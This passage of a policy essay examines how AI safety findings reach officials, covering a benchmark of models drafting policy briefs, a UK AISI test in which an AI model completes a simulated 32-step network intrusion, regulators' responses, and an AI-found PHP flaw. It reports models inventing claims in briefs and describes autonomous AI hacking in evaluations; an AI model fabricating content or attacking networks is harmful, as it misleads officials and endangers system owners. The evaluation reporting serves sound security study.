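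The list also omits what happens in a critical sector after officials draft a rule. If the rule is about AI in hospitals, for example, a regulator still has to interpret it and a hospital has to pay to comply with it.

### Could a language model write the brief?

If too few people can turn a paper into a brief, language models might make up the shortage. *Sci2Pol* (Wu, Furnas and colleagues, 2025) tested how well they do it. The researchers found 85 scientific papers whose authors had also published a policy brief about them, in four Nature journals, on energy, climate change, cities and sustainability, and in a journal of health and social behaviour. From these and two existing test sets, they built 18 tasks in five groups: completing a text, understanding it, summarising it, writing all or part of a brief, and checking claims against the paper. The multiple-choice tasks had right answers,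 and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the written ones.

Of the 13 models tested, Grok-3-beta had the highest average score, 77.0 out of 100, and a small Llama model had the lowest, 56.6. The averages include both writing tasks, where Grok scored 86.7, and completing and reordering text, where it scored only 50.8. The writing scores matter more to officials, who don't need a model to predict the next sentence of a brief that already exists. Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model, came sixth overall but scored 84.8 for writing, close to the top score.

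Wu and colleagues then trained three open-weight models on 639 further pairs of papers and briefs, selected from 5.6 million policy documents with the help of another language model. The training raised the average score of all three. They report that the trained Gemma-3-27B beat DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, but the scores were 73.43 and 73.35 with margins of more than one point, so the two effectively tied. The training also lowered Gemma's writing score to 81.5.

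The models also made mistakes that would matter to a minister. They left out important findings, invented claims, wrote too technically and gave vague recommendations. For example, GPT-4o's summary of a paper on removing carbon dioxide from the air omitted the main figures. According to the paper, the most ambitious national plans would remove an extra 0.5 billion tonnes a year by 2030 and 1.9 billion by 2050.

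These briefs were also easier to write than most advice. Each covers a single paper, none of the journals specialises in AI safety, and the format allows only implications stated in the paper. A high score therefore shows that a model can report what scientists wanted policymakers to know, but not that it can think of another option, find out what it would cost, or discover that the minister rejected it last year. All 13 models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well write better briefs, but someone would still need to tell them which options the minister had rejected.

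### Sorting the guidance that already exists

A hospital that has already decided to adopt AI needs instructions more than a brief, and many instructions already exist. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, counted 7,741 recommendations in 52 guidance documents on AI. Some overlapped or contradicted each other, and CSET condensed the full set into 258.

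In *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026) collected more than 1,200 papers, industry reports and other resources that explain how to carry out such recommendations, and sorted them into practices that an organisation can adopt. For each practice, they identified the stage of adoption, whether it applies to the whole organisation or only to a particular system, model or set of data, and which team would probably do the work. They also linked each practice to the recommendation behind it, so that staff can explain to their managers why they are doing it.

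Someone who buys software for a hospital could turn to the section on acquiring AI, find the steps her team is responsible for, and read only the resources listed there. Reading all 1,200 resources at half an hour each would take her 600 hours, or about 16 working weeks.

Crichton and colleagues say they stopped collecting material in late 2025, focused mostly on generative AI and advanced models, and wrote for organisations in any sector. They call the result a baseline and tell readers to look for guidance specific to their own use. A water company could use it to plan tests of a chatbot, but would need to look elsewhere for advice on pressure waves in pipes. CSET plans a later phase that applies the guidance to particular uses.

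CSET's numbers measure how much advice exists and how far a team can condense it, but not whether any organisation followed the advice or had fewer failures afterwards. With fairly little effort, CSET could learn something about whether organisations follow the advice by asking ten of them to use the guide for a real purchase and note which steps they skipped.

### Moving people instead of papers

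Officials can't ask a document follow-up questions, so other groups train specialists and help them into jobs close to decision-makers. In the United States, TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places fellows in government and think tanks. GovAI runs three-month fellowships in London and Washington, in which fellows do a supervised research project and attend seminars. It also takes on researchers for a year and has sent some staff to work temporarily at other organisations, including the OECD and the British department that contains UK AISI.

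GovAI received about 18,000 applications in 2025 and hosted 81 fellows, though the director's introduction to its report gives the number as 74. About 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish.

That figure shows many of them stay in the field. It doesn't show how much the fellowship contributed, because GovAI accepts fewer than one application in 200, and people that strong might have found such jobs anyway. A better measure would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place. If 50% of that group had jobs in AI governance a year later, the fellowship would have raised the share by 10 percentage points.

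"AI governance" is also a broad category. Former fellows have gone to Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well as to UK AISI and the US Senate. GovAI doesn't mention any bank supervisor, health regulator or utility among their destinations, so its report doesn't help much in judging whether fellowships supply experts to critical sectors.

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation in Washington, has its fellows develop policy proposals. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) includes a memo on Executive Order 14409. Under this order, the US government tests the hacking abilities of new AI models and helps select "trusted partners", including critical infrastructure firms, to receive the most capable ones early. The memo criticises the fact that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the secret test and alone decides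 which models meet its threshold. It also criticises the lack of published criteria for becoming a partner.

The memo proposes that federally funded research centres run the tests and the NSA make the final decision. It describes a five-step process and estimates that it would cost $30m to $75m in the first year and $20m to $50m a year after that, with a one-year pilot as a cheaper alternative. It also asks the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for partners. This would help small utilities, which currently can't tell whether they might qualify for access to a model that could find the holes in their networks before an attacker does.

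This is much closer to decision-ready advice than a general call for oversight, because an official could estimate its cost, amend it or refuse it. The weak point is its claim that the research centres would have no stake in the result. AI developers don't pay them, but the Defense Department does, and the NSA is part of that department. FAS reports how many people applied and what some fellows propose, but it doesn't report that an agency has adopted any proposal. It is too early to expect that, because the fellows are in the autumn 2026 group.

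### Recommend, or only inform?

The Swift Centre's entrants had to make a recommendation, while the International AI Safety Report avoids making any. One argument for making recommendations is that if the expert who understands a test presents only the evidence, an official who understands it less well will write the recommendation in 48 hours. A recommendation with reasons also gives critics something specific to dispute.

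Those who think experts should inform but not recommend reply, as supporters of scientific panels do, that people who dislike a recommendation will attack the science. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official and a senior adviser to the safety report, defended the report's restraint on a panel in February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). She said that governments have different policies and concerns, so the report shouldn't direct what they do with the evidence. But even a document that only informs can favor some policies slightly. Nelson also said that the report's sections end with "some nods to policy", and she hoped it would give politicians more courage.

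On the same panel, the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, proposed something in between. Scientists, economists and other social scientists would list reasonable policy options, including doing nothing, and describe the likely consequences of each without choosing one. (The summary on Digital Watch credits the idea to Nelson as well, but it was Bengio who set it out.)

For the invented hospitals, such a list could show that doing nothing is cheapest on average if the chance of an attack is below 15%, buying backups is cheapest if it is between 15% and 30%, and buying new systems is cheapest if it is higher. The minister would get most of the benefit of a recommendation and could still judge the risk herself.

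The list would not be neutral, though. The £50m damage estimate includes somebody's judgement of how bad it is to cancel an operation. If a minister put the damage at £100m, both thresholds would halve, and at a 20% chance she should buy the new systems. Whoever writes the list also chooses which options to include. If they left out the backups, doing nothing would look best at a 20% chance and £50m of damage.

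Bengio also said on the panel that scientists who write something official should claim only what they are "totally sure about", especially if policymakers will use it. This standard makes his proposal harder to carry out, because nobody can be totally sure what a regulation will do. People who draft policy options would have to relax the standard and give probabilities, much as the Swift Centre's forecasters did, and would need to tell readers which standard each part of the text met.

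Whether advice should make a recommendation or set out options probably depends on who asked for it. A minister who commissions a four-page memo can reject its recommendation and will have to defend whatever she does, so including one does little harm. A document that 30 governments share would do better with options. Either can fail if officials don't recognise the problem it addresses. Josephine Teo, the Singaporean minister on the panel, said that nearly every policymaker she meets is upset about harmful AI-generated images, and that she risks losing her South-East Asian colleagues' attention if the discussion seems too theoretical.

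### Who pays, and for what

These groups are independent of government, and often of AI companies, but they still need funding. GovAI spent $11.9m in 2025, nearly twice what it spent in 2024. The funders it names include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy.

A critic can object that a few donors with similar worries about AI may pay for the research, the fellowships and the think tanks that later hire the fellows. A minister who consults these groups might hear one opinion several times and mistake it for independent agreement. This can happen without any donor dictating a conclusion, if donors fund people who already find it plausible. The groups also share people. For example, CSET's interim executive director sits on GovAI's board.

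Defenders can reply that every funder has interests. Governments like research that supports their policies, and AI companies have a more obvious interest than any charity. GovAI also names its main funders, so readers can take them into account. These points fairly answer the claim that donors are worse than the alternatives, but they don't show that the advice is balanced. GovAI also has ties to AI companies that its list of funders doesn't show. It advises frontier AI developers on their safety frameworks, and some of its former fellows work for them. These ties give its researchers useful knowledge, but also a reason not to offend the people who supply it.

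Independent groups would benefit from taking funding from opposed sides, as the Health Effects Institute does. For example, a water industry association and a consumer group could each pay half the cost of a few memos on AI in water treatment.

The other common objection is that outsiders present advocacy as expertise. Whittlestone recommends proposals that reduce risks from AI and also serve goals that ministers already have, such as preparing for cyber attacks on critical infrastructure. She anticipates the charge of stealth advocacy, and insists that a proposal must "genuinely" serve the other goal and that nobody should promote it under false pretences. One practical test is whether the minister would still want the policy after hearing the group's own reason for proposing it. Emergency planning for hospitals would easily pass this test, but a rule that a group wrote to slow down frontier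 AI and promoted as help for small businesses would fail.

Honesty matters more when outsiders supply finished drafts, because an official with 48 hours will probably keep much of the wording and most of the options. The Swift Centre's organiser sees this as an advantage, and it is when the proposal is good, but the outsider who supplies the draft also decides what the discussion is about. Even a four-page memo can include a line on who paid for it and a paragraph on the best option the author rejected.

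If the advice turns out badly, the minister has to answer for it, while the group that gave it may lose nothing. Groups that publish forecasts are a partial exception, because anyone can check later whether the events happened. But judging a forecaster's accuracy takes many forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five unrelated events a 20% chance when the true chance is 40%. He would expect one of them to happen, and the chance that at most one does is still about one in three, so a reader could easily conclude that he had been right.

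## Whether testing a model tells a bank or a utility what to do

The Swift Centre's entrants had only forecasts to base their memos on, whereas British ministers had a new test result in April 2026. Over the next three months, the ministers, the financial authorities and the cyber security agencies of five countries all told businesses how to respond to AI models that can hack. Their documents show how one finding changed on its way from the laboratory to the banks and utilities that had to act on it.

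### A simulated attack with nobody defending

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but gave it only to selected partners. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the model before the launch. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes AISI's test on The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network. Taking full control of the network requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

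The testers told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the testers did not penalize the model for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once it had access. The institute could not say for sure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

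Ten attempts are also too few to estimate the model's success rate precisely. For three successes in ten, the exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 6.7%, the model would succeed three or more times in only one of every 40 such tests. If it were 65.2%, three or fewer successes would be equally rare. The result shows that the model can complete the attack, but not that it does so 30% of the time.

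The invented water company should buy its £2m control if the yearly chance of an incident passes 2%, but that range is too wide to show whether it does. Suppose that each year one such company in twenty has an intruder on its network who uses a model like this, and that the company's network is exactly like the simulated one. At a 30% success rate, the yearly chance of an incident is 1.5%, so the company should not buy. But across the whole range of success rates, the yearly chance runs from 0.3% to 3.3%, which includes values above and below 2%.

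The absence of defenders from the test could matter more than the small number of attempts. Suppose the company's monitoring has a 5% chance of noticing the intruder at each of the 32 steps, and staff then stop the attack. The intruder would get through all 32 steps unnoticed only 19% of the time (0.95 to the 32nd power). The yearly chance of an incident would fall from 1.5% to 0.3%, and at the top of the interval it would be 0.6%. On these figures, the company should not spend the £2m, even if the true success rate is at the top of the interval.

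The 5% is invented, and UK AISI's range could not supply a real figure because it had no monitoring for intruders. The institute said it would build ranges with monitoring and live incident response. The test may also have understated the danger. The institute limited each attempt to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and the model was still improving when it reached that limit, so an attacker with more money might do better.

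### What the ministers kept and left out

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly leaves advice for businesses to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* explains that the two bodies had already written together about how defenders could use AI to strengthen systems, detect attackers and respond to them. After the Mythos test, AISI itself gave a short paragraph of recommendations, which were to install security updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep good logs.

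Kendall and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, took the finding to business leaders across the country in *AI cyber threats*, an open letter of 15 April (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They repeated the institute's judgement that Mythos was substantially more capable at cyber attacks than any model it had assessed before. They asked boards to discuss cyber risk at their next meeting if they had not done so recently. They also asked companies to get certified under Cyber Essentials, a government-backed scheme of basic protections, to follow the NCSC's advice, and to join its free Early Warning service, which tells organisations about possible attacks on them.

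The ministers addressed the same letter to small firms and large banks, and left out the number of attempts, the access the testers had given the model, and the absence of defenders. For many readers this made little difference. UK AISI's range may resemble a small accountancy firm's network quite well, because no one watches that network at night either. But a large bank employs a team to watch its network, so knowing that the range had no defenders could reverse the conclusion for the bank.

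Their claim about speed changed more. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that, in the UK AI Security Institute's assessment, frontier model capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, explains the measurements. The institute had indeed estimated eight months in November 2025. In February 2026 it internally revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model moved this only to between 4.1 and 5.0. The paper gives a figure of exactly four months only for the institute's reading of data from METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI does software tasks, and only when those data include Mythos Preview.

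The institute had also measured something much narrower than "capabilities". It estimated how long an expert would need for each of a set of self-contained hacking exercises, then calculated the length of exercise that a model could complete 80% of the time with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was 16 minutes. After a year, it would be about 45 minutes if the length doubles every eight months, about 94 if it doubles every 4.7 months, and 128 if it doubles every four months. These differences are large for someone forecasting AI progress, but none of the three numbers measures a bank's chance of being hacked.

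The ministers may have seen a newer private estimate, and four months could be more accurate than 4.7. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both did much better than the earlier trend predicted. They did so well on the longest exercises that the test, which had only six exercises of eight hours or more, could hardly measure them. The institute said it was unclear whether they marked a new trend.

The next day, Assured's chief information security officer, Nick Harris, repeated the shorter version of the claim in the company's *UK Government Writes Open Letter to UK Businesses on AI Risk* (2026), saying that capabilities were doubling every four months and crediting the finding to the institute. He also mentioned that the tests took place in controlled conditions with little defence, an important detail that the ministers had omitted.

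### An unsolved test, solved within weeks

A water company would have been more interested in UK AISI's other cyber range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April. The institute warned against reading much into this, because the model got stuck in the parts that represent ordinary office computing. The test therefore gave little evidence of how well a model could attack the controllers themselves.

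In May the AI Security Institute reported that a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the same model's development, completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and The Last Ones in six of ten. The exact 95% confidence interval for six in ten is about 26% to 88%, which overlaps heavily with April's 7% to 65%. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, the newer one would have six or more of those successes about 18% of the time by chance. The scores on The Last Ones are therefore weak evidence that the model had improved.

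Better evidence came from *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), in which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into one index. Epoch AI found the newer version much stronger than the early one and about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. It also identified the newer version as the one Anthropic's partners had received on 7 April. If that is right, the ministers' letter relied on tests of a weaker model than the one already in use when they wrote it.

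When a model fails all ten attempts at a task, the 95% interval for its success rate still runs up to 31%, so it could succeed almost one time in three on a task labelled "unsolved". Epoch AI lists every other model as failing all ten attempts at Cooling Tower, but ten failures are too few to treat those models as harmless to a plant.

Specific claims about what models can't do tend to go out of date fastest, and they are the claims that tempt directors to postpone spending. A board paper that said "no model can yet complete a simulated attack on an industrial plant" would have been wrong within about a month, though advice to separate the plant's network from the office network would still have been right. The invented water company could deal with this by writing down in advance which result would reopen the decision, such as the first time a model completes a simulated attack on an industrial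 plant with monitoring switched on.

### What the banks heard, and the utilities didn't

The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, which the Bank of England convenes, discussed Mythos at a meeting on 22 April. Bloomberg Law's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) reports that the group concluded the financial industry was prepared for these developments and the opportunities they would bring. The group moved from a finding about a model to a conclusion about firms, which UK AISI's test couldn't support because it included no bank's defences. "Prepared" is also hard for an outsider to check. A more specific claim, such as that members could repair a critical flaw in every exposed system within 48 hours, could later prove true or false.

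The tone had changed by 15 May, when Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury issued a joint statement. They told firms to take action and said that those which had spent too little on basic security would become more and more exposed. They also made a stronger claim about the models than UK AISI had in April, saying that current models' cyber capabilities already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, at higher speed, greater scale and lower cost. They didn't repeat the institute's doubt about well-defended systems.

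The authorities added much of the detail a bank would need. They told firms to find, rank and repair more weaknesses, faster, using automation where appropriate, while controlling the risk that hurried repairs would disrupt services. They also said firms should know which outside software they depend on, including open-source software, and should take account of systems that suppliers no longer support when deciding what to invest in. The authorities suggested checking insurance and considering automated defences, and noted that none of this was meant to introduce new expectations.

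On 22 June the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (2026) widened the audience again, to leaders in every industry in their five countries. They gave no test results. Instead of repeating the argument about doubling times, they warned that the timeline was months rather than years. They listed five actions: exposing fewer systems, installing updates faster, dealing with unsupported systems, tightening access controls and rehearsing for incidents.

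One of those actions came close to addressing a utility's problem. The agencies noted that delays in updating are especially risky for operational systems with long update cycles. A water engineer would recognise this problem, but she would still need to know whether she could stop a pump controller to update it, and how to protect it until then. The agencies' earlier guidance on operational technology would be of limited help because it deals mainly with AI that a plant uses, whereas the concern with Mythos was AI that attacks a plant.

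In July the Bank of England started a smaller forum for people who do the technical work. The Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) describes the members as systemically important deposit-takers and financial market infrastructures (such as clearing houses) that belong to groups headquartered in Britain. The FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC also take part. Members share what they have learned from using frontier AI for cyber defence, and the Bank publishes articles on the main themes, chiefly for cyber security and AI practitioners.

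The forum added experience of real systems, which the laboratory result lacked, but it again set no new regulatory expectations. The Bank acknowledges that some of the material will go out of date. Only the largest institutions can be members, though a small building society can read the published articles.

In their April letter, Kendall and Jarvis promised that regulators would issue advice for regulated sectors. Banks received it within a month. Neither the Five Eyes call nor any of the British documents that followed the letter was written mainly for water or energy companies.

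### The same kind of model on real government code

UK AISI's ranges did not show whether AI could find weaknesses in systems that people use. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and the science and technology department, tested this on the government's own software. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes weekly sessions in which staff used frontier models to search code that departments had already published, with help from specialists from the NCSC and UK AISI. Nine government organisations took part for a month, spending £13,000 on tokens and recording 407 findings.

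Some of the 407 weaknesses were serious. One let an outsider post a specially written comment on a proposed change to a digital service's code, and the machine that handled the changes would run the comment's text as a program. An attacker might have been able to steal the passwords and other secrets stored there. Departments repaired all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

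The £13,000 works out at about £32 per finding, which covers identifying a possible problem but not fixing it. Some findings were already known, and other protections covered them. The UK government doesn't give the number of critical findings or the cost of the staff who checked the findings, and the staff may well have cost more than the tokens.

The teams chose their own methods. One team passed each set of code through six AI agents, each challenging the one before, and a person then checked every line of the result. In one case an agent downgraded a finding after discovering a backup mechanism. Another team ran ordinary scanning programs first, then used models to investigate what the programs had flagged. A third turned an audit of hundreds of services into reusable instructions for the model. The best results came from giving models narrow jobs within a planned process, and many models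 close to the frontier did about equally well at scanning code. A company without access to the newest model could therefore still get useful results.

Models produced possible findings much faster than people could check them. Suppose a company's scan produces 400 findings, of which eight are critical, and its engineers can repair 20 a month. If they work through the list in random order, they will repair an average of 0.4 critical weaknesses in the first month. If someone ranks the list well first, the engineers can repair all eight in that month. A better scanner that produced 800 findings would make matters worse for a company that couldn't rank them.

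Repair was a separate problem because every finding had to join the department's existing queue for updates. The trial was also easier than a utility's task would be. Government staff could change the code themselves, and because it was already public, they could send it to an AI company with little further review. A water company usually can't read or change the code in its pump controllers, because the manufacturer owns it. The coordination centre plans to extend the work to unpublished code and to more departments.

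### Was it only cyber hygiene?

Harris called the ministers' letter sensible but "nothing new", and thought it had very little to offer about the future. The officials largely agreed that their advice was not new. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that the right steps against AI-driven threats were the same "cyber hygiene measures" as before, and the Five Eyes cyber security agencies described their actions as "not new, but … now urgent".

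Their defence is that faster attackers make old advice more valuable. Suppose a company installs updates every 30 days, and a supplier publishes the repair for a flaw at a random point in that cycle. If attackers need 20 days to work out from the repair how to exploit the flaw, the company is exposed for an average of 1.7 days per flaw. If AI cuts those 20 days to one, the average rises to 14 days. Updating weekly would reduce the average to 2.6 days. A weekly schedule that once seemed a waste of staff time might now be well worth paying for.

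The evidence supports the assumption about speed. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at writing working attacks on known flaws, but was less sure that it was better at finding new ones. Companies using Mythos recorded a far larger number of serious flaws that spring, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100m of credits to pay for the searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI still concluded that companies would have to install updates much faster if such models became widely available.

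Writing to boards also made sense, because directors control the money and answer to customers for interruptions. An IT manager can't decide alone to interrupt a payment service every week or replace an unsupported system. But "apply security updates regularly" could mean either the monthly schedule or the weekly one. The ministers told directors that the subject was urgent, referred businesses to Cyber Essentials for the details, and gave no new deadline. Directors had to work out for themselves how much faster their company should act.

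Nobody seems to have published a count of boards that changed a budget or an update schedule because of the letter. The government could partly measure the letter's effect by comparing applications for Cyber Essentials and Early Warning in the months before and after 15 April. That would show whether the letter prompted companies to take the easiest steps, but not whether they became harder to attack.

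### The PHP flaws of October

Six months after the letter, a real emergency tested the advice. Almost 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language that runs on web servers, according to the internet company Cloudflare. LBC's *Websites around the world taken offline after AI finds ‘critical’ security flaw* reported that Ryan Austin, a researcher at the security company Calif, had found a critical problem in PHP in August with the help of an advanced OpenAI model. The problem consisted of two related flaws that an attacker could use to run commands on a server without a password. ITPro's *Update issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* reported that each was rated 9.2 on the standard severity scale.

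OpenAI worked with researchers and PHP's developers for about two months on a fix. It briefed the NCSC the week before the announcement, according to LBC's *Thirty-two Government services offline amid PHP cybersecurity issue*, and the NCSC then helped security companies prepare protections for their customers. The developers planned to release the fix on Thursday 22 October but brought it forward to Wednesday after details leaked.

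OpenAI said that, as far as it knew, AI had found the flaws before attackers did, which gave defenders time to prepare. But Amazon detected attempts to exploit the flaws in the days before the announcement. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before it, hundreds of thousands in the two hours after it, and then millions, so a monthly update schedule would have been far too slow.

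The NCSC's instructions were far more specific than the spring advice. Xinhua's *32 British gov't services offline amid PHP security threat* (2026) reports that the NCSC told organisations to find every system that uses PHP, begin with those exposed to the internet, and install the repaired version. Those that could not do so should apply temporary protections or, if that was impossible or too slow, consider taking the system offline. Organisations that could neither update nor disconnect immediately should look for signs of a break-in before they changed anything. The advice was almost entirely decision-ready, but each organisation had to work out for itself what it would lose by disconnecting.

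On Thursday, 32 British government services were offline and four were partly unavailable. Baroness Lloyd, the responsible minister, told the House of Lords that this was largely a precaution while staff installed updates. News' *UK government reports disruption to 32 services amid cybersecurity issue* (2026) also quotes her saying that the NCSC had sent 50,000 notifications to businesses and other organisations. Downing Street said no large public-facing critical service was affected. The homepages of the Office for Budget Responsibility and of Oxfordshire and Hillingdon councils had gone offline but were working again by early Thursday afternoon.

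Other countries and sectors did much the same. France's interior ministry put all its websites into maintenance mode, and Finland's state IT provider disconnected some public services. Business Standard's *Governments, firms rush to patch PHP flaws as cyberattacks surge globally* (2026) reported that in Japan, Mizuho's banking and securities businesses halted services, Mitsubishi UFJ suspended some online services, and several airlines took systems offline. It was unclear how many of the attempted attacks had succeeded.

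None of this shows that the advice from April to July helped, though it was certainly relevant. Firms that had followed the financial authorities' statement would have had a list of their open-source software, and those that had followed the Five Eyes call would have had fewer systems exposed. One supplier quoted in Professional Security's *Security issue affecting PHP* thought the hardest part for many organisations would be finding every affected system, including forgotten websites, rather than repairing them. The warning about unsupported systems also applied, because PHP's developers no longer update versions before 8.2.

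But Finnish and Japanese organisations took similar action, though neither the British letter nor the Five Eyes call was addressed to them. The emergency alert and the early briefing from OpenAI are therefore more likely explanations for Britain's quick response than the general advice in spring. The number of services offline doesn't settle the matter either. A department might have disconnected a website because it was following the NCSC's instructions carefully, or because it had been slow to prepare and had no better choice.

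The right choice also varied between organisations. An online bank that loses £200,000 for each hour it is disconnected, and would lose £50m in a break-in, should disconnect if the chance of a break-in exceeds 0.4% an hour. For a council website that loses £500 an hour and would lose £1m in a break-in, the threshold is 0.05% an hour. The NCSC could not calculate thresholds for 50,000 organisations, but banks and councils could work out their own before the next emergency.

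A useful study would compare how many hours different organisations took to find and repair their PHP systems. The NCSC could check whether members of Early Warning were faster than similar organisations outside it, and regulators could ask firms whether they changed anything after the spring advice. Since careful organisations are more likely to join such a service, even a large difference would not by itself show that membership made them faster.

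Less than a month later, PHP's developers released another round of urgent fixes, including fixes for 18 numbered vulnerabilities in one version, according to Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws*. The release was another chance to collect the evidence, and an organisation that had listed its PHP systems in October could reuse that list.

The April range test measured whether a model could move through a weakly defended network once it was inside, so the result would not have given anyone a reason to prepare for PHP in particular. The October emergency began with a flaw in software that almost everybody shared. Ministers then put money into finding such flaws. On 24 October, The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported plans for AI tools to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure, and another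 £120m for UK AISI.

### What bank supervisors plan to check

The financial regulators went further on 19 November, when the FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, proposed joint guidance on cyber resilience. The guidance contains no new rules, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026) reports that the PRA will give the subject materially greater weight in its supervision. The regulators would expect all the firms covered to use the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, which sets out the results that good security should achieve and signs that a firm has achieved them.

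This answers part of the complaint about hygiene. The advice is still familiar, but a supervisor can now ask a bank to show its results against a common standard. The guidance also includes a demanding test that a bank can rehearse. According to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance*, a firm should be able to rebuild its critical systems from scratch without relying on backups that an attacker may have corrupted.

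The proposals don't remove the conflict banks faced over PHP. A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) warns that disconnecting a system to contain an attack can push an important service past its impact tolerance, the most disruption the firm has decided the service can bear. A bank could therefore face questions from its supervisor whether it disconnects or stays online.

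Firms reported 38 cyber incidents to the FCA in October, the second-highest monthly total in five years, though the figure doesn't show how many involved PHP. LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow* gives 26 February 2027 as the closing date for comments on the guidance, so banks will wait more than ten months from the Mythos test for the final wording of their supervisors' expectations.

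## Whether written advice or lasting relationships change decisions

OpenAI briefed the NCSC about the PHP flaws, and a week later the NCSC sent out 50,000 written notifications. People who want safety research to reach regulators disagree about whether briefings or written notifications deserve more money.

Some people think research goes unused because it arrives late, is too long or leaves out the options, so they want better briefs, like the four-page memos in the Swift Centre's competition. Others take the "loading dock" criticism further and argue that officials act on research when they already work with the people who produced it and have a routine for adopting it. A charity with £100,000 could perhaps commission 20 briefs or place one specialist in a regulator's office for a year.

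Four studies test parts of this dispute. None of them concerns AI safety.

### Brazilian mayors and a 45-minute talk

The best evidence that telling officials about research can change their decisions comes from *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021), which reports two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. At a convention in Brasília, the researchers invited the mayors of 881 municipalities, chosen at random from 1,818, to a session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. A presenter explained what randomised trials had found about such letters, and attendees left with a printed brief.

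Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked municipal officials whether they sent reminder letters. In the control group, 32% of municipalities did. Attending the 45-minute session raised the chance of sending letters by 10 percentage points, a large effect for such a short meeting. But only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation raised the chance by about 3.8 points, or roughly 33 more municipalities out of 881 sending letters.

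In the other experiment, 764 officials could give up lottery tickets to learn the result of a study on early childhood programmes, and on average they gave up tickets worth about $36. About three quarters changed their beliefs after seeing the result, and they changed them more when the study was larger. Lack of interest therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle.

The session combined a talk, a brief and a host the mayors trusted, so the effect of the brief alone is unknown. Hjort and colleagues also accept that a recommendation presented without evidence might have worked as well. Reminder letters are cheap, and mayors have a great deal of power over local policy. A water regulator, by contrast, usually has to consult companies before changing a rule and be ready to defend the change in court.

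### American cities that had both the brief and the relationship

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 US cities. The North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team, which uses behavioural science to improve public services, ran the trials with city staff between 2015 and 2019. Most tested a low-cost letter or online message, such as a simpler notice about an unpaid fine. City staff helped design the messages. Afterwards the team gave the staff a report a few pages long and presented the results to city leaders.

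These cities had almost everything that advocates of written advice or of lasting relationships could want, yet they adopted the tested message after only 27% of the trials. The strength of the evidence made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the messages that had produced a statistically significant improvement and 25% of those that had made things worse.

Whether the city already sent a message mattered far more. When the trial had changed an existing message, the city kept the new version in 14 of 21 cases. When the trial had needed a new message, the city kept sending it in only 6 of 52. Researchers and members of nudge units had predicted a gap of 11 percentage points between the two rates, but the actual gap was 55.

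Forgetting is a poor explanation for cities' failure to adopt messages that worked in trials. DellaVigna and colleagues report that 14 of the 15 city contacts who recalled their trial's results years later had them right. When the researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt successful messages, they ranked priority from their leaders near the top and stronger evidence near the bottom.

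The trials provide some evidence that lasting relationships affect decisions. Cities adopted 33% of the messages when their contact for the trial still worked there, and 19% when that person had left. But every trial involved a working relationship, so the study can't show how many messages the cities would have adopted from a brief alone. The researchers also didn't assign existing and new messages at random. The gap in adoption between the two remained when they compared trials within the same city, which makes differences between cities an unlikely explanation, but departments may still have had other reasons to favour the messages they already sent.

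The Brazilian data fit this pattern. DellaVigna and colleagues reanalysed them and estimated that the session had persuaded more of the municipalities that already sent taxpayers a message than of those that didn't. They say another model could also explain the result.

### Congressional offices with researchers on call

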